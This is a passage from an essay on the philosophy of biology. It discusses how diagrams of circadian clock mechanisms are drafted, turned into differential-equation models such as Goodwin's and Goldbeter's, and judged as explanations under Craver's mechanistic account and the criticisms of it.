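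A month later the team had two new versions, both with a diamond in the middle containing all four states. One kept the single cell and laid a curve over it to show the amount of KaiC through the day, so time ran from left to right along the curve but clockwise around the diamond. The other showed a separate cell for each state, arranged around the diamond. The first author preferred the single cell, but the rest of the team preferred the version with several. A revision of that version from 25 April became the published figure. It had extra, paler KaiC shapes to show that a cell contains many copies of the protein, not all in the same state.

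Positions on the page had to show where the proteins are in the cell, what state they are in and what time it is, and a single cell left no room for all three. Even after the team gave up the single cell, the April version with several cells still had its oval outline, although the oval no longer represented anything.

### Whether drafting produces understanding

Sheredos and Bechtel propose that researchers start with what the psychologist Barbara Tversky calls a cognitive collage. The team knows its main hypothesis, its graphs and its experimental methods, but these are only partly connected, and nobody has a single picture of how they fit together. The first sketch is an attempt to make one. It is likely to include irrelevant detail or leave out relevant detail, and its mistakes can be hard to get rid of, as the returning states in one case and the leftover oval in the other suggest. The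 alternative, which Sheredos and Bechtel call the epiphenomenalist view, is that both teams already understood their results and were only looking for a good way to present them, so the drafting had no effect on what the scientists thought.

They give two arguments against the rival view. They argue that much of the teams' knowledge was already in graphs, so the teams can't have struggled merely because they had to turn it into pictures. They also argue that the teams produced too many diagrams to have lacked the ability to draw them. Neither argument is very strong. A graph of one measurement is much easier to design than a picture of a whole mechanism, and we would also expect a long series of rejected drafts from people who know what they want to say but can't find a clear way to draw it.

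A more useful question is whether a revision changed what a reader could predict from the diagram. The April version of Paddock's figure shows how RpaA affects each class of promoter, so a reader can work out what happens in a cell without RpaA, which nobody could have done from the January draft. The proposed mechanism had become more definite during the months of drafting. By contrast, every version of Cohen's figure had the same main message, that the proteins are spread out by day and gathered at one end by night. The four states of KaiC were also well known before the team added them. Those revisions mostly made the figure easier to follow and connected it to existing knowledge, which fits the rival view at least as well.

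Even Paddock's case is not decisive. The researchers widened the paper's focus between January and March to include RpaA, so the January draft may have been a good figure for a narrower paper. The other states of KaiC may also have come back for a reason that seemed sensible at the time, and they are easier to call irrelevant once the final version exists. The dates also show only when the researchers drew something, which they could have worked out earlier in conversation or while writing the text.

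Drawing probably helps to some extent. The final figure has two similar networks with opposite effects, and Sheredos and Bechtel doubt that anyone could compare them without both on paper. Bechtel notes that cognitive scientists have found differences between the reasoning people can do with physical diagrams and with imagined ones. This shows that having a diagram helps people reason, but most redrafting could still be for the benefit of readers.

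Two papers from one laboratory can show that understanding and drawing sometimes develop over the same period, but not how often this happens or which leads to the other. Researchers could give several groups of biologists the same results, ask some to draw the mechanism and others to describe it in writing, and then compare how well they predict the effect of a new mutation. A simpler check would be to see whether the claims about RpaA appeared first in the drawings or in the prose, since Sheredos and Bechtel had drafts of both.

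## Calculating whether the drawn mechanism would work

A diagram can include every known part of a biological clock without showing whether the clock would keep going. The simplest check is to follow the arrows mentally and work out what each part does to the next. This works well for some mechanisms, but biologists usually need equations for a feedback loop.

### Running a diagram in the head

The psychologist Mary Hegarty calls this kind of reasoning mental animation. In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, she defines it as inferring how a mechanical system behaves from a static diagram. Bechtel describes 1992 experiments in which Hegarty showed people a diagram of a pulley system and asked how particular parts would move if someone pulled the rope. She recorded their errors, how long they took and where they looked.

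When Hegarty asked people about a part of a pulley system, they took longer and made more errors if more parts lay between it and the rope. They typically looked at that part and the ones before it in the causal chain, not the ones after it. She concluded that people imagine the parts moving one at a time, in causal order, although the parts of a real pulley system all move at once. In a follow-up experiment, some questions required people to reason backwards, from the motion of a later part to that of an earlier one. People were slower and made more errors on these questions, and their eyes still tended to move forwards along the chain.

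People can sometimes use a rule instead. Daniel Schwartz and John Black described rows of gears to participants and asked which way the last gear would turn. Participants imitated the gears one by one with their hands. Once they had learned that the first and last gears turn the same way if the number of gears is odd, they gestured less. In *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, Munoz Rubke (2025) similarly concludes that mechanical reasoning combines mental simulation with beliefs and rules of thumb.

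Biologists studying the clock had a rule of thumb that negative feedback can produce oscillations. Bechtel writes in *Mechanists Must be Holists Too!* that Hardin, Hall and Rosbash knew this when they proposed their loop in 1990. But most negative feedback systems settle into a steady state, so the rule doesn't show that a particular loop will keep oscillating. Mental animation doesn't show it either, because a reader following PER around the loop would trace the same steps even if the oscillations shrank each day until they stopped. To work out whether the oscillations would last, the reader would have to track several amounts that change at once, at rates that depend on one another.

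### From arrows to equations

Modellers write a differential equation for each amount. The equation gives the amount's rate of change at any moment, which is the rate of everything adding to it minus the rate of everything taking away from it.

In *Diagrams as locality aids for explanation and model construction in cell biology*, Jones and Wolkenhauer (2012) argue that diagrams help with this because they are locality aids, which "group together information that is to be used together". A modeller finds the symbol for a substance, looks at the arrows that touch it and writes a term for each. In a list of sentences, the same information could be spread over many lines. Larkin and Simon had found a similar advantage in a problem about which weights would balance a set of pulleys. In the diagram, the facts needed for each step were close together, whereas someone using a written description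 had to search for them repeatedly.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2013), in *Roles of Diagrams in Computational Modeling of Mechanisms*, apply the idea to models of the clock, beginning with one that Brian Goodwin published in 1963. Nobody knew any of the clock's parts then, so Goodwin borrowed the arrangement that bacteria use to control their lactose genes. In his diagram, a gene produces mRNA (X), the mRNA produces an enzyme (Y), and the enzyme produces a substance (Z) that represses the gene. Each of the three has one arrow for its production and one for its decay, which gives three equations:

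```
dX/dt = k1/(1 + Z^n) − k4·X
dY/dt = k2·X − k5·Y
dZ/dt = k3·Y − k6·Z
```

Here dX/dt is the rate of change of X, and k1 to k6 are constants that set the speed of each process. The exponent n sets how sharply transcription falls as Z increases, and represents the number of repressor molecules that must act together.

Goodwin ran the equations on an analog computer and concluded that they would oscillate indefinitely if n was 2 or 3, which is realistic for molecules. In 1968 Griffith ran them on a digital computer and found that n had to be greater than 8, which is not. (Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the limit as 9, but later modellers got oscillations with n equal to 9.)

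The 8 can be derived by following a small wave round the loop. The wave persists only if it returns in step and at least as large as it started. Repression turns every rise into a fall, which shifts the wave by half a cycle, so the three stages together must delay it by the other half, or 180 degrees. If they decay at equal rates, each delays it by 60 degrees and passes on only half of its height (the cosine of 60 degrees), leaving an eighth after three stages. Repression must therefore magnify a percentage change in Z at least eightfold. A term with exponent n always magnifies it by less than n, so n must be greater than 8. Unequal decay rates make the requirement stricter.

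Griffith concluded that a gene controlled by a single product of its own could never in practice sustain oscillations. But this conclusion depended on Goodwin's equations as well as the loop. In those equations, each substance decays in proportion to its amount, and other equations could fit the same diagram.

### Goldbeter's model of the fly clock

Goldbeter (1995), in *A model for circadian oscillations in the Drosophila period protein (PER)*, modelled the feedback of PER on its own gene. Biologists had found by then that fly cells attach several phosphate groups to PER, and he included two such steps, both reversible. PER with two phosphates either breaks down or enters the nucleus, where it inhibits transcription. A simplified version of his diagram looks like this:

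```
gene ---> M ---> broken down
 |        :
 |        v
 |        P0 <---> P1 <---> P2 ---> broken down
 |                          ^
 |                          |
 |                          v
 +------- inhibits -------- PN  (inside the nucleus)
```

M is the concentration of *per* mRNA. P0, P1 and P2 are the concentrations of PER outside the nucleus with no, one and two phosphates, and PN is the concentration of PER inside it. The dotted line is translation. Each process has its own term:

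| Process | Term | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcription, inhibited by PN | vs·KI^n/(KI^n + PN^n) | vs = 0.76, KI = 1, n = 4 |
| Breakdown of mRNA | vm·M/(Km + M) | vm = 0.65, Km = 0.5 |
| Translation | ks·M | ks = 0.38 |
| Adding the first phosphate | V1·P0/(K1 + P0) | V1 = 3.2, K1 = 2 |
| Removing the first phosphate | V2·P1/(K2 + P1) | V2 = 1.58, K2 = 2 |
| Adding the second phosphate | V3·P1/(K3 + P1) | V3 = 5, K3 = 2 |
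| Removing the second phosphate | V4·P2/(K4 + P2) | V4 = 2.5, K4 = 2 |
| Breakdown of PER | vd·P2/(Kd + P2) | vd = 0.95, Kd = 0.2 |
| Entering the nucleus | k1·P2 | k1 = 1.9 |
| Leaving the nucleus | k2·PN | k2 = 1.3 |

vs, vm, vd and V1 to V4 are maximum rates, in units of concentration per hour. KI is the concentration of nuclear PER that halves transcription, and n sets how steeply transcription falls. Each of the other constants with a capital K is the concentration at which the corresponding reaction runs at half its maximum rate. The lowercase constants ks, k1 and k2 are rates per hour for each unit of the substance, and k1 is unrelated to K1.

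To write the equation for P2, a modeller collects the five terms for the arrows that touch it: two that add to it and three that take away from it. Doing this for each substance gives the whole model. Here the name of each process stands for its term in the table:

```
dM/dt  = transcription − mRNA breakdown

dP0/dt = translation − first phosphate added + first phosphate removed

dP1/dt = first phosphate added − first phosphate removed
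         − second phosphate added + second phosphate removed

dP2/dt = second phosphate added − second phosphate removed
         − PER breakdown − entering nucleus + leaving nucleus

dPN/dt = entering nucleus − leaving nucleus
```

With the terms put in, the last equation becomes dPN/dt = k1·P2 − k2·PN.

The modeller also has to know what kind of process each arrow represents. Adding a phosphate turns P0 into P1, so its term appears with a minus sign in the equation for P0 and a plus sign in the equation for P1. Translation doesn't use up mRNA, so its term appears only in the equation for P0, although the line also touches M. Inhibition doesn't use up PER or produce anything, so it has no term of its own and only changes the rate of transcription. The diagram shows which quantities are related, but a modeller who treated every arrow as a conversion would get the wrong equations.

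The transcription term works like a switch. With n = 4, transcription runs at 94% of its maximum when PN is 0.5, at 50% when PN is 1 and at 6% when PN is 2. The terms for breakdown and for phosphates level off because a cell has a limited amount of each enzyme. For instance, doubling P2 from 1 to 2 raises the rate of PER breakdown by only about 9%.

Lloyd's *A Model For Circadian PER Oscillations In Drosophila* provides a version of the model that a computer can run. It starts with M, the mRNA concentration, at 0.6 and PN at 1.1. Transcription then adds mRNA at 0.76/(1 + 1.1^4), or 0.308 per hour, and breakdown removes it at 0.65 × 0.6/1.1, or 0.355 per hour, so mRNA falls at about 0.05 per hour. The computer calculates all five rates this way, changes each concentration slightly, and repeats the calculation with the new values, advancing at most a hundredth of an hour each time.

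The five concentrations rise and fall in a cycle of about 24 hours, and the cycle doesn't fade. The mRNA peaks several hours before the total amount of PER, as it does in flies.

Goldbeter's model oscillates with n = 4, partly because it has more stages than Goodwin's. In a simple chain of five equal stages, each would need to delay a wave by only 36 degrees, and about a third of the wave's amplitude would remain at the end instead of an eighth. It also helps that breakdown levels off as the mRNA builds up. If the transcription rate rises 10% from 0.325, the mRNA level would eventually settle 22% higher, compared with 10% higher under Goodwin's kind of decay.

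### Changing one rate

Suppose a mutation made fly cells break down PER faster. Someone reading the diagram could argue that the cycle should get shorter, because PER would disappear sooner and let the gene switch back on, or that it should get longer, because PER would take longer to build up and switch the gene off.

Gérard, Gonze and Goldbeter (2009), in *Dependence of the period on the rate of protein degradation*, calculated how the period changes with vd, the maximum rate of PER breakdown, when everything else stays the same. The period got longer as they raised vd from 0.5 to 0.95 and then 2.25. The model oscillates only if vd lies between two critical values. (They give concentrations in nanomolar and Lloyd gives them in micromolar, but the numbers are the same, so the period is too.) Goldbeter had suggested in 1995 that the *per* mutants might differ from normal flies in how fast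 they break down PER. In his model, the short-period flies would break it down more slowly.

Gérard and colleagues then compared this model with two others that have the same basic loop:

| Model | Equations | When the protein breaks down faster, the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldbeter's | 5 | Gets longer |
| A similar model without phosphates | 3 | Gets longer up to a point, then shorter |
| A version of Goodwin's | 3 | Gets shorter |

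The version of Goodwin's model agrees with experiments on the bread mould *Neurospora*, in which strains with a shorter-lived clock protein have shorter cycles. Goldbeter's diagram may still be right for the mould, because Gérard and colleagues could make Goldbeter's model behave like either of the others by changing its parameter values. They found that the period gets longer when enzymes add phosphates slowly and are close to their maximum rate, and shorter when the reactions are fast and the enzymes are far from that maximum.

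Their clearest case is an even simpler model with only mRNA, protein and a fixed delay. They changed one term so that protein breakdown levelled off as the amount of protein increased, instead of rising in proportion to it. Faster breakdown then lengthened the period instead of shortening it. A diagram of the model would look the same before and after the change. So someone could predict from the arrows that breakdown affects the period, but not whether faster breakdown would lengthen or shorten it.

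### What a working model proves

Goldbeter's calculation shows that the mechanism he drew could produce a lasting daily rhythm, which was an achievement after Griffith's result. It doesn't show that flies keep time this way. Philosophers call such an account a how-possibly model.

Even the 24-hour period is weak evidence. Doubling every rate in the model makes it go through the same cycle in half the time, so a modeller can give any oscillating set of equations a 24-hour period by scaling its rates. Measured rates would rule out this scaling, but Gérard and colleagues wrote in 2009 that biologists had still not measured them precisely.

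The model also can't show how PER inhibits its gene. The transcription term assumes only that more PER in the nucleus means less transcription, so it would look much the same if PER acted on the gene directly or through CLK and CYC. Goldbeter's diagram doesn't include TIM, PER's partner in flies, and the model oscillates without it. Leloup and Goldbeter (1998) later added TIM, and their model reproduced the measured responses to light pulses of both normal flies and the short-period mutant. This is better evidence, because a modeller can't match the shape of a response curve just by speeding up or slowing down the whole model. But a wrong diagram might still pass such a test. A model of the gene loop that biologists drew for cyanobacteria in 1998 could presumably have oscillated too, although three of the bacteria's proteins turned out to keep time without any genes.

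### Building a loop in bacteria

Another way to test a drawn mechanism is to build it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe how Jesse Stricker and colleagues did this in the bacterium *E. coli* in 2008, using a design inspired by the fly clock. They put the same promoter in front of three genes. One gene produces AraC, which activates the promoter, and another produces LacI, which represses it. The third produces a green fluorescent protein, which let the researchers watch the promoter's activity rise and fall.

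Stricker and colleagues first drew the circuit, then used the diagram to write equations. The modeled circuit oscillated only under a narrow range of conditions, depending especially on the level of IPTG, a chemical that weakens repression by LacI. They then built the circuit in bacteria from the same diagram. To their surprise, the bacteria oscillated under almost all the conditions they tried.

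The researchers went back to the diagram to look for processes they had left out. New proteins have to fold, join into groups and bind to DNA before they can affect a gene, which takes time. When they added these steps to the diagram and the equations, the model closely matched the bacteria. They concluded that the oscillations depended on the delays these steps caused.

This is stronger evidence that a loop of this kind can work in a living cell than a calculation would be. But the proteins in the bacteria had to fold whether or not the original diagram showed folding, so the experiment's success didn't show that the diagram was complete. The diagram was good enough to build from, but it left out the steps that explained why the circuit worked so reliably. The experiment is also weak evidence about flies, because the bacteria contained none of the fly's clock proteins.

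### Whether the diagram still explains

Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the term "dynamic mechanistic explanation" for an account that combines a mechanism with a model of its behaviour over time. They contrast it with a basic mechanistic explanation, in which operations happen in sequence and a reader can check them by imagining each in turn. Bechtel argues that feedback loops have proved much harder to fit into the basic account than Machamer and colleagues assumed, which is why biologists turn to computational models.

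In a dynamic mechanistic explanation, the diagram also shows what each change to the model represents. In 2003 Jean-Christophe Leloup and Goldbeter published a 16-equation model of the mammalian clock. Their diagram had an arrow from light to the transcription of *Per*, so they imitated day and night by switching the maximum rate of that transcription between a high value and a low one. They also studied advanced sleep phase syndrome, in which people naturally fall asleep at about 7 p.m. and wake at about 3 a.m. Some families with the condition have a mutation that affects how an enzyme adds phosphate to PER. When they changed the parameter on the arrow for that reaction, the model reproduced the syndrome's characteristics.

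Other results would have been very hard to guess from the diagram's arrows. Stopping the production of PER stopped the rhythm, and then increasing the production of BMAL1 restored it with a period of about 19 hours.

Once all the predictions come from the equations, the diagram arguably no longer explains anything and is only an aid for the modeller. It seems to add no information, since the equations and the definitions of their symbols contain every arrow, and a patient reader could redraw Goldbeter's diagram from them. Jones and Wolkenhauer call diagrams indispensable for explaining and for building models. This is most plausible as a claim about what people need, because few could write 16 connected equations correctly without a drawing.

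But the equations explain the rhythm only because their symbols stand for parts and operations. A cosine curve with a period of 24 hours could match the daily rise and fall of *per* mRNA about as well as Goldbeter's model does. Yet it couldn't be used to predict the effect of a mutation that changes how fast PER breaks down, because nothing in the curve stands for breakdown. Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly point out that a biologist could reject a large value of n in Griffith's result as unrealistic only because n represented a number of molecules. Without that connection to a mechanism, modellers could judge whether a value was reasonable only by how well the model fit the data.

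The simulation looks somewhat like the older kind of explanation by deduction, since the computer derives the rhythm from equations and starting values. Jones and Wolkenhauer accept that diagrams can support explanations from laws as well as from mechanisms. But Goldbeter's equations describe what one protein and its mRNA do in a fly's cells. They are not general laws of biology, and they would have to change if biologists found another step.

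How much the diagram explains therefore depends on the question. The line from PER back to its gene is enough to explain why *per* mRNA falls during the night. Explaining why the rhythm doesn't fade, or why a mutant's day lasts 19 hours instead of 24, requires the numbers as well. Goldbeter (2002), who has built many of these models, still says that finding the mechanism of an oscillation is largely a matter of identifying the feedback at its core, which a diagram can show.

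## When a diagram explains

The 1998 diagram of the cyanobacterial clock fitted nearly everything biologists then knew about the rhythm, but a different mechanism turned out to produce it. So a diagram can match a behaviour without explaining it. In 2006 Craver set out what else an explanatory model needs, and his standards apply to diagrams as well as equations.

### Describing and explaining

Ptolemy's system of circles predicted where the planets would appear in the night sky, but nobody now thinks the circles explain why the planets move. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends as it enters glass, but not why it bends. Craver calls such models "phenomenal". They give the right output for each input without describing what happens in between.

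Craver gives a practical reason to distinguish an explanation from even a very accurate description. A person who knows the mechanism can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, including when the usual pattern would break down. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, those three kept using the far end. Craver takes this to mean that they had learned a rule without understanding the trap. The evidence is weak, because using the far end had no disadvantage, but it illustrates his point that a rule may stop being useful when someone changes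 the apparatus.

His main example is the nerve impulse, a brief rise and fall in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published this equation for the total current through the membrane of a squid's giant axon:

```
I = C·dV/dt + GK·n^4·(V − VK) + GNa·m^3·h·(V − VNa) + GL·(V − VL)
```

V is how far the voltage is from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the other terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and all other ions. Each ion current is a conductance (how easily the ions get through) multiplied by the difference between V and the value at which that current stops.

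GK and GNa are the maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, change with voltage and time, and together set the conductance at any moment. The potassium conductance is 6% of its maximum when n is 0.5 and 66% when n is 0.9. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly, while h falls and n rises more slowly. Sodium therefore flows in and raises the voltage. Then the sodium conductance falls and potassium flows out, which lowers the voltage again.

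The equation gives the size, shape and speed of the impulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively had in mind. In that mechanism, sodium can cross the membrane at a given place only when three particles are in position and a fourth, blocking particle is absent. If m is the chance that each of the three is in position, and h is the chance that the blocking particle is absent, the chance that sodium can cross is m × m × m × h. But Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen this expression because it fitted their measurements. They could have used one variable for sodium, but found two easier to fit. Other equations might have predicted the impulse equally well and suggested different particles, or no particles at all.

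Craver concludes that the equations for n, m and h describe how the conductances change but don't explain why. The particles were at most a how-possibly model, which describes parts that could produce the phenomenon if they existed. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, for example, but most people don't multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce the phenomenon, and a how-plausibly model falls somewhere between the two, depending on how well it fits what researchers already know.

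### From possible parts to real ones

In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue that ions cross the membrane through protein channels with gates. Hille recalled that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Craver gives five signs that a part is real, all of which ion channels eventually showed:

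- It has a stable set of properties. Biochemists worked out the channels' sequences and much of their structure.
- Independent methods detect it. Researchers recorded the current through single channels, crystallised them and saw them with electron microscopes.
- Researchers can use it to change other things, such as the cell's voltage.
- It exists in the conditions that the explanation is about, and not only in a contrived experiment.
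- It makes a difference to the phenomenon.

He says there is no clear threshold at which a hypothetical part becomes a real one.

A fuller description of the phenomenon also helps to eliminate wrong models. Two models may predict the same normal impulse but make different predictions about what happens when tetrodotoxin, a poison, blocks the sodium channels, or when an experimenter holds the voltage fixed. A correct model of the channel must also account for side effects that seem to play no part in the cell's signalling, such as the very small amount of charge that moves across the membrane when sodium channels open. The turning coil of charges in Machamer and colleagues' example accounts for this movement.

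Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, rejects Craver's verdict on the equations. He argues that Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately abstracted from the molecules, and that their model explains the whole cell's behaviour as the product of many small events.

*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) gives an example that helps show where the two sides differ. If someone heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops, the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because that is what it states. Similarly, Hodgkin and Huxley's equation helps explain why the voltage rises and falls, given how the conductances change, but not why the conductances change that way. Craver accepted in 2006 that the equation explains a good deal when combined with a circuit diagram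 of the membrane and an account of how the channels work. He and Levy seem to agree about most of what the equation does, but they disagree about whether anyone could claim to have explained the impulse before knowing about the channels.

### Mapping a clock diagram onto a clock

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the demand for real parts into a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. It applies to explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience, and has two conditions:

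- The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
- The dependencies that the model posits among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

The marks in a diagram can easily be treated as variables. Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly describe computational models of biological mechanisms as having variables or terms that correspond to properties of parts and operations. Robins and Craver (2009) use the circadian clock in *Biological Clocks* to present their account of mechanistic explanation and its common failures.

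The 2008 diagram of the mammalian clock by Takahashi and colleagues makes a good test, because later experiments supported some of its marks better than others:

| Mark | What it should correspond to | Does it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ovals for PER and CRY | Two kinds of protein | Yes. Biologists have purified them and can delete their genes |
| Boundary of the nucleus | A membrane | Yes |
| Arrow across the boundary | PER and CRY entering the nucleus together | Yes |
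| Link from CLOCK and BMAL1 to the genes for PER and CRY | The two proteins keeping those genes active | Yes |
| Inhibiting line from PER and CRY | The pair blocking CLOCK and BMAL1 | Partly. CRY can block them alone, and the pair seems to remove them from the DNA |
| Distance between two genes on the page | Nothing | The question doesn't arise |

The answers also depend on the phenomenon being explained. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* reports that many individual neurons in the suprachiasmatic nucleus work as clocks. Takahashi's diagram shows what happens inside one cell. If the phenomenon is a mouse's daily pattern of running, the diagram lacks whatever synchronizes those neurons.

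Whether the diagram as a whole passes depends on how strictly one reads the requirement. The original wording seems to cover every variable, so a diagram with one inaccurate line would fail. On Siegel and Craver's weaker reading, a model has to reveal only some details of the mechanism, which is enough to distinguish it from a redescription of the phenomenon. But almost any diagram with a few real proteins would pass that test, including the 1998 diagram of the cyanobacterial clock. The requirement is therefore more useful for checking each mark in a diagram than for judging the whole diagram.

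### Testing whether a part belongs

Some parts of a system don't belong in a diagram of its mechanism. Nerve cells contain DNA, for instance, but the DNA isn't part of the mechanism that gives an impulse its shape. In 2007 Craver proposed a test for membership called mutual manipulability. To show that a part belongs to a mechanism, it is enough to show that changing what the part does changes the behaviour of the whole, and that changing the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does.

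In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich explain the experiments with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The suspected component of the mechanism behind this response is a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML.

| Kind of experiment | What the researcher does | Result if ALML is a component |
| --- | --- | --- |
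| Inhibiting the part | Removes or silences ALML, then taps the head | The worm fails to back up normally |
| Stimulating the part | Delivers current to ALML | The worm backs up |
| Activating the whole | Taps the head and records from ALML | ALML fires as the worm backs up |

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that nobody can properly change the whole to see what happens to a part. Craver had taken his idea of an intervention from Woodward, which requires an experimenter testing whether X affects Y to change X without also changing Y by some other route. But a worm's backward movement consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so nobody can change the movement without changing some of those parts too. In short, according to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, one variable is part of the other, so no one can manipulate them independently.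 If such an experiment did work, it would seem to show that a whole causes changes in its own parts, which both sides consider impossible because a cause and its effect have to be distinct.

Craver and colleagues reply that the experimenter intervenes on the start of the process and not on the whole of it. They think a diagram contributed to the confusion. Craver's 2007 figure had the whole above its parts, with grey arrows for interventions and measurements that seemed to jut in and out of the mechanism. This layout suggested that wholes and parts act on each other. Their new diagram runs from an input to an output, roughly like this:

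```
tap on head --> ALML fires --> other neurons fire --> muscles contract --> worm moves back
  (input)                                                                     (output)
```

The whole is the process that leads from the tap to the movement. The three experiments then test ordinary causal claims: that the tap makes ALML fire, that ALML's firing can make the worm move back, and that the tap doesn't have its normal effect without ALML. If all three are true, ALML lies causally between the tap and the movement. Craver and colleagues say this is what it means to be a component.

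They also require the part's activity to match across the experiments. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. Both are called "activation", but the touch never produces the steady firing. The amount of activity must match too. Brushing a worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing can't stimulate it enough to do that.

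This matching condition would have been useful in research on cyanobacteria in 1998. Under the original test, Ishiura and colleagues' results look like good evidence that daily changes in *kai* gene activity helped to keep time. But they stimulated a gene by making it constantly overactive, which stopped the rhythm instead of driving it. Because this stimulation did not match the gene's daily rise and fall, the evidence would not have met the 2021 conditions.

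A circadian clock is harder to describe in terms of inputs and outputs than a worm's response to a tap, because the clock's rhythm continues in constant darkness, with no outside stimulus to start it. Craver and colleagues say that feedback should be understood as a sequence in time. A biologist could, for example, treat the state of the cell at one dawn as the input and its state at the next dawn as the output.

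They claim only that passing these tests is enough to show that something is a component, and accept that some components will fail. For example, a bicycle won't go without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that joins the pedal cranks, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. The E-boxes in the mammalian clock are probably components of this kind, since their DNA sequence stays the same all day. Backups cause a different problem. Removing one kidney may not visibly affect how the body regulates the concentration of its blood, because the other takes over, even though both normally do the work.

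In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that the new test no longer captures the relation between part and whole that the old one was meant to test, only ordinary causation between separate events. Tapping a worm's head, they say, changes the input to its response, whereas changing the response itself would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes much the same criticism. Baumgartner and Casini add that the new test can't show that something isn't a component. Craver had used the old test to argue that the changes in blood flow that brain scanners detect are not part of the mechanism that performs a mental task. If genuine components can fail the new test, it can't support that kind of argument.

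Whether membership is a special relation or a kind of causation matters little when judging a diagram, because the same experiments support the same arrows either way. The lack of a test for what can be left out matters more, because every diagram leaves out nearly everything in the cell. In practice, researchers can often check for the known reasons why a component might fail a test for membership. For example, one gene may back up another, so they can remove two similar genes together, as van der Horst and colleagues did with the *Cry* genes.

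### Whether the mechanism or the diagram explains

Craver holds that the mechanism itself explains a phenomenon, and that a diagram conveys the explanation. He follows the philosopher Wesley Salmon, for whom explaining something means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. People's purposes determine which question they ask, but Craver thinks it is an objective fact whether a given detail is relevant to that question. A reader can feel satisfied by a diagram full of filler terms and still not understand the mechanism.

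Bechtel and Abrahamsen accept that mechanisms are real but say that a mechanism in nature doesn't explain anything. People do the explaining, using diagrams, sentences, equations or ideas in their heads. Biological mechanisms worked long before anyone used them to explain anything. People also propose incorrect explanations, which can't be mechanisms in nature because the mechanisms they describe don't exist.

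Their view gives the reader a larger role. They observe that scientists often glance at a paper's abstract and then turn to the main figures, using the captions and text as commentary. They also quote the biochemist Christian de Duve on how he discovered the lysosome, a small structure inside cells. When an experiment on a liver enzyme unexpectedly failed, he remembered Albert Claude's diagrams showing cell particles clumping together in acid. He concluded that the enzyme was probably attached to a particle like these.

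The philosopher Phyllis Illari argues that each side has identified a real constraint. A good explanation has to fit the mechanism in the world, and people have to be able to understand and use it. This seems right for diagrams, which can fail in either way. The 1998 cyanobacterial diagram was easy enough to follow but wrong about what kept time. A reader would learn almost nothing about why a cell has a daily rhythm from an accurate list of the positions of all its atoms.

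Once both constraints are accepted, much of the dispute is about the word "explanation". The choice of definition still has some effect on how one describes a correct diagram that nobody can follow. Craver could say that the explanation exists but the diagram communicates it badly. On Bechtel and Abrahamsen's view, nobody has yet explained anything with the diagram.

### How much detail is enough

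Craver wrote in 2006 that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon, but that such a description would be unwieldy and would not help people understand anything. Critics have paid more attention to the ideal. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross attributes to Kaplan and Craver the claim that models explain more as they include more relevant detail, and rejects both that claim and the mapping requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* records that Craver denies being committed to the view that more details are better.

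In 2020, Craver and Kaplan answered the critics by arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. If the question is why a mutant fly has a 19-hour cycle when a normal fly has a 24-hour one, a detail that is the same in both flies and affects both in the same way is irrelevant. It may become relevant if the question is why flies have a rhythm at all.

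Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that leaving out detail can make a representation explanatory, because some behaviour depends more on how parts are connected than on what they are. For example, Ueda's reduced diagram of the mammalian clock keeps the ring of repression but leaves out the proteins. If other rings with the same pattern also oscillate, naming the proteins does little to explain why this one does. Some facts about rates probably still matter, though, since Griffith's calculations for Goodwin's loop showed that the right connections don't guarantee a lasting rhythm.

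Craver and Kaplan can accept most of this, because they can call the proteins' names irrelevant to that question. The remaining dispute is whether a simpler diagram explains better or only has other advantages, such as being easier to use.

Other critics deny that every explanation needs a mechanism. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf argues that psychological models of how people recognise and categorise objects are not mechanistic but can meet the same standards for a good explanation. Ross gives the example of a mathematical model that explains why neurons with very different molecular parts fire in the same pattern.

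In *Explaining Features of Fine-Grained Phenomena*, Bechtel describes a case from circadian clock research in which an abstract representation of the phenomenon explained one of its features. The misleading jump from delay to advance in some phase response curves suggests how this can work. Someone can understand the jump from how a strong pulse of light resets the clock, without knowing any of the clock's parts.

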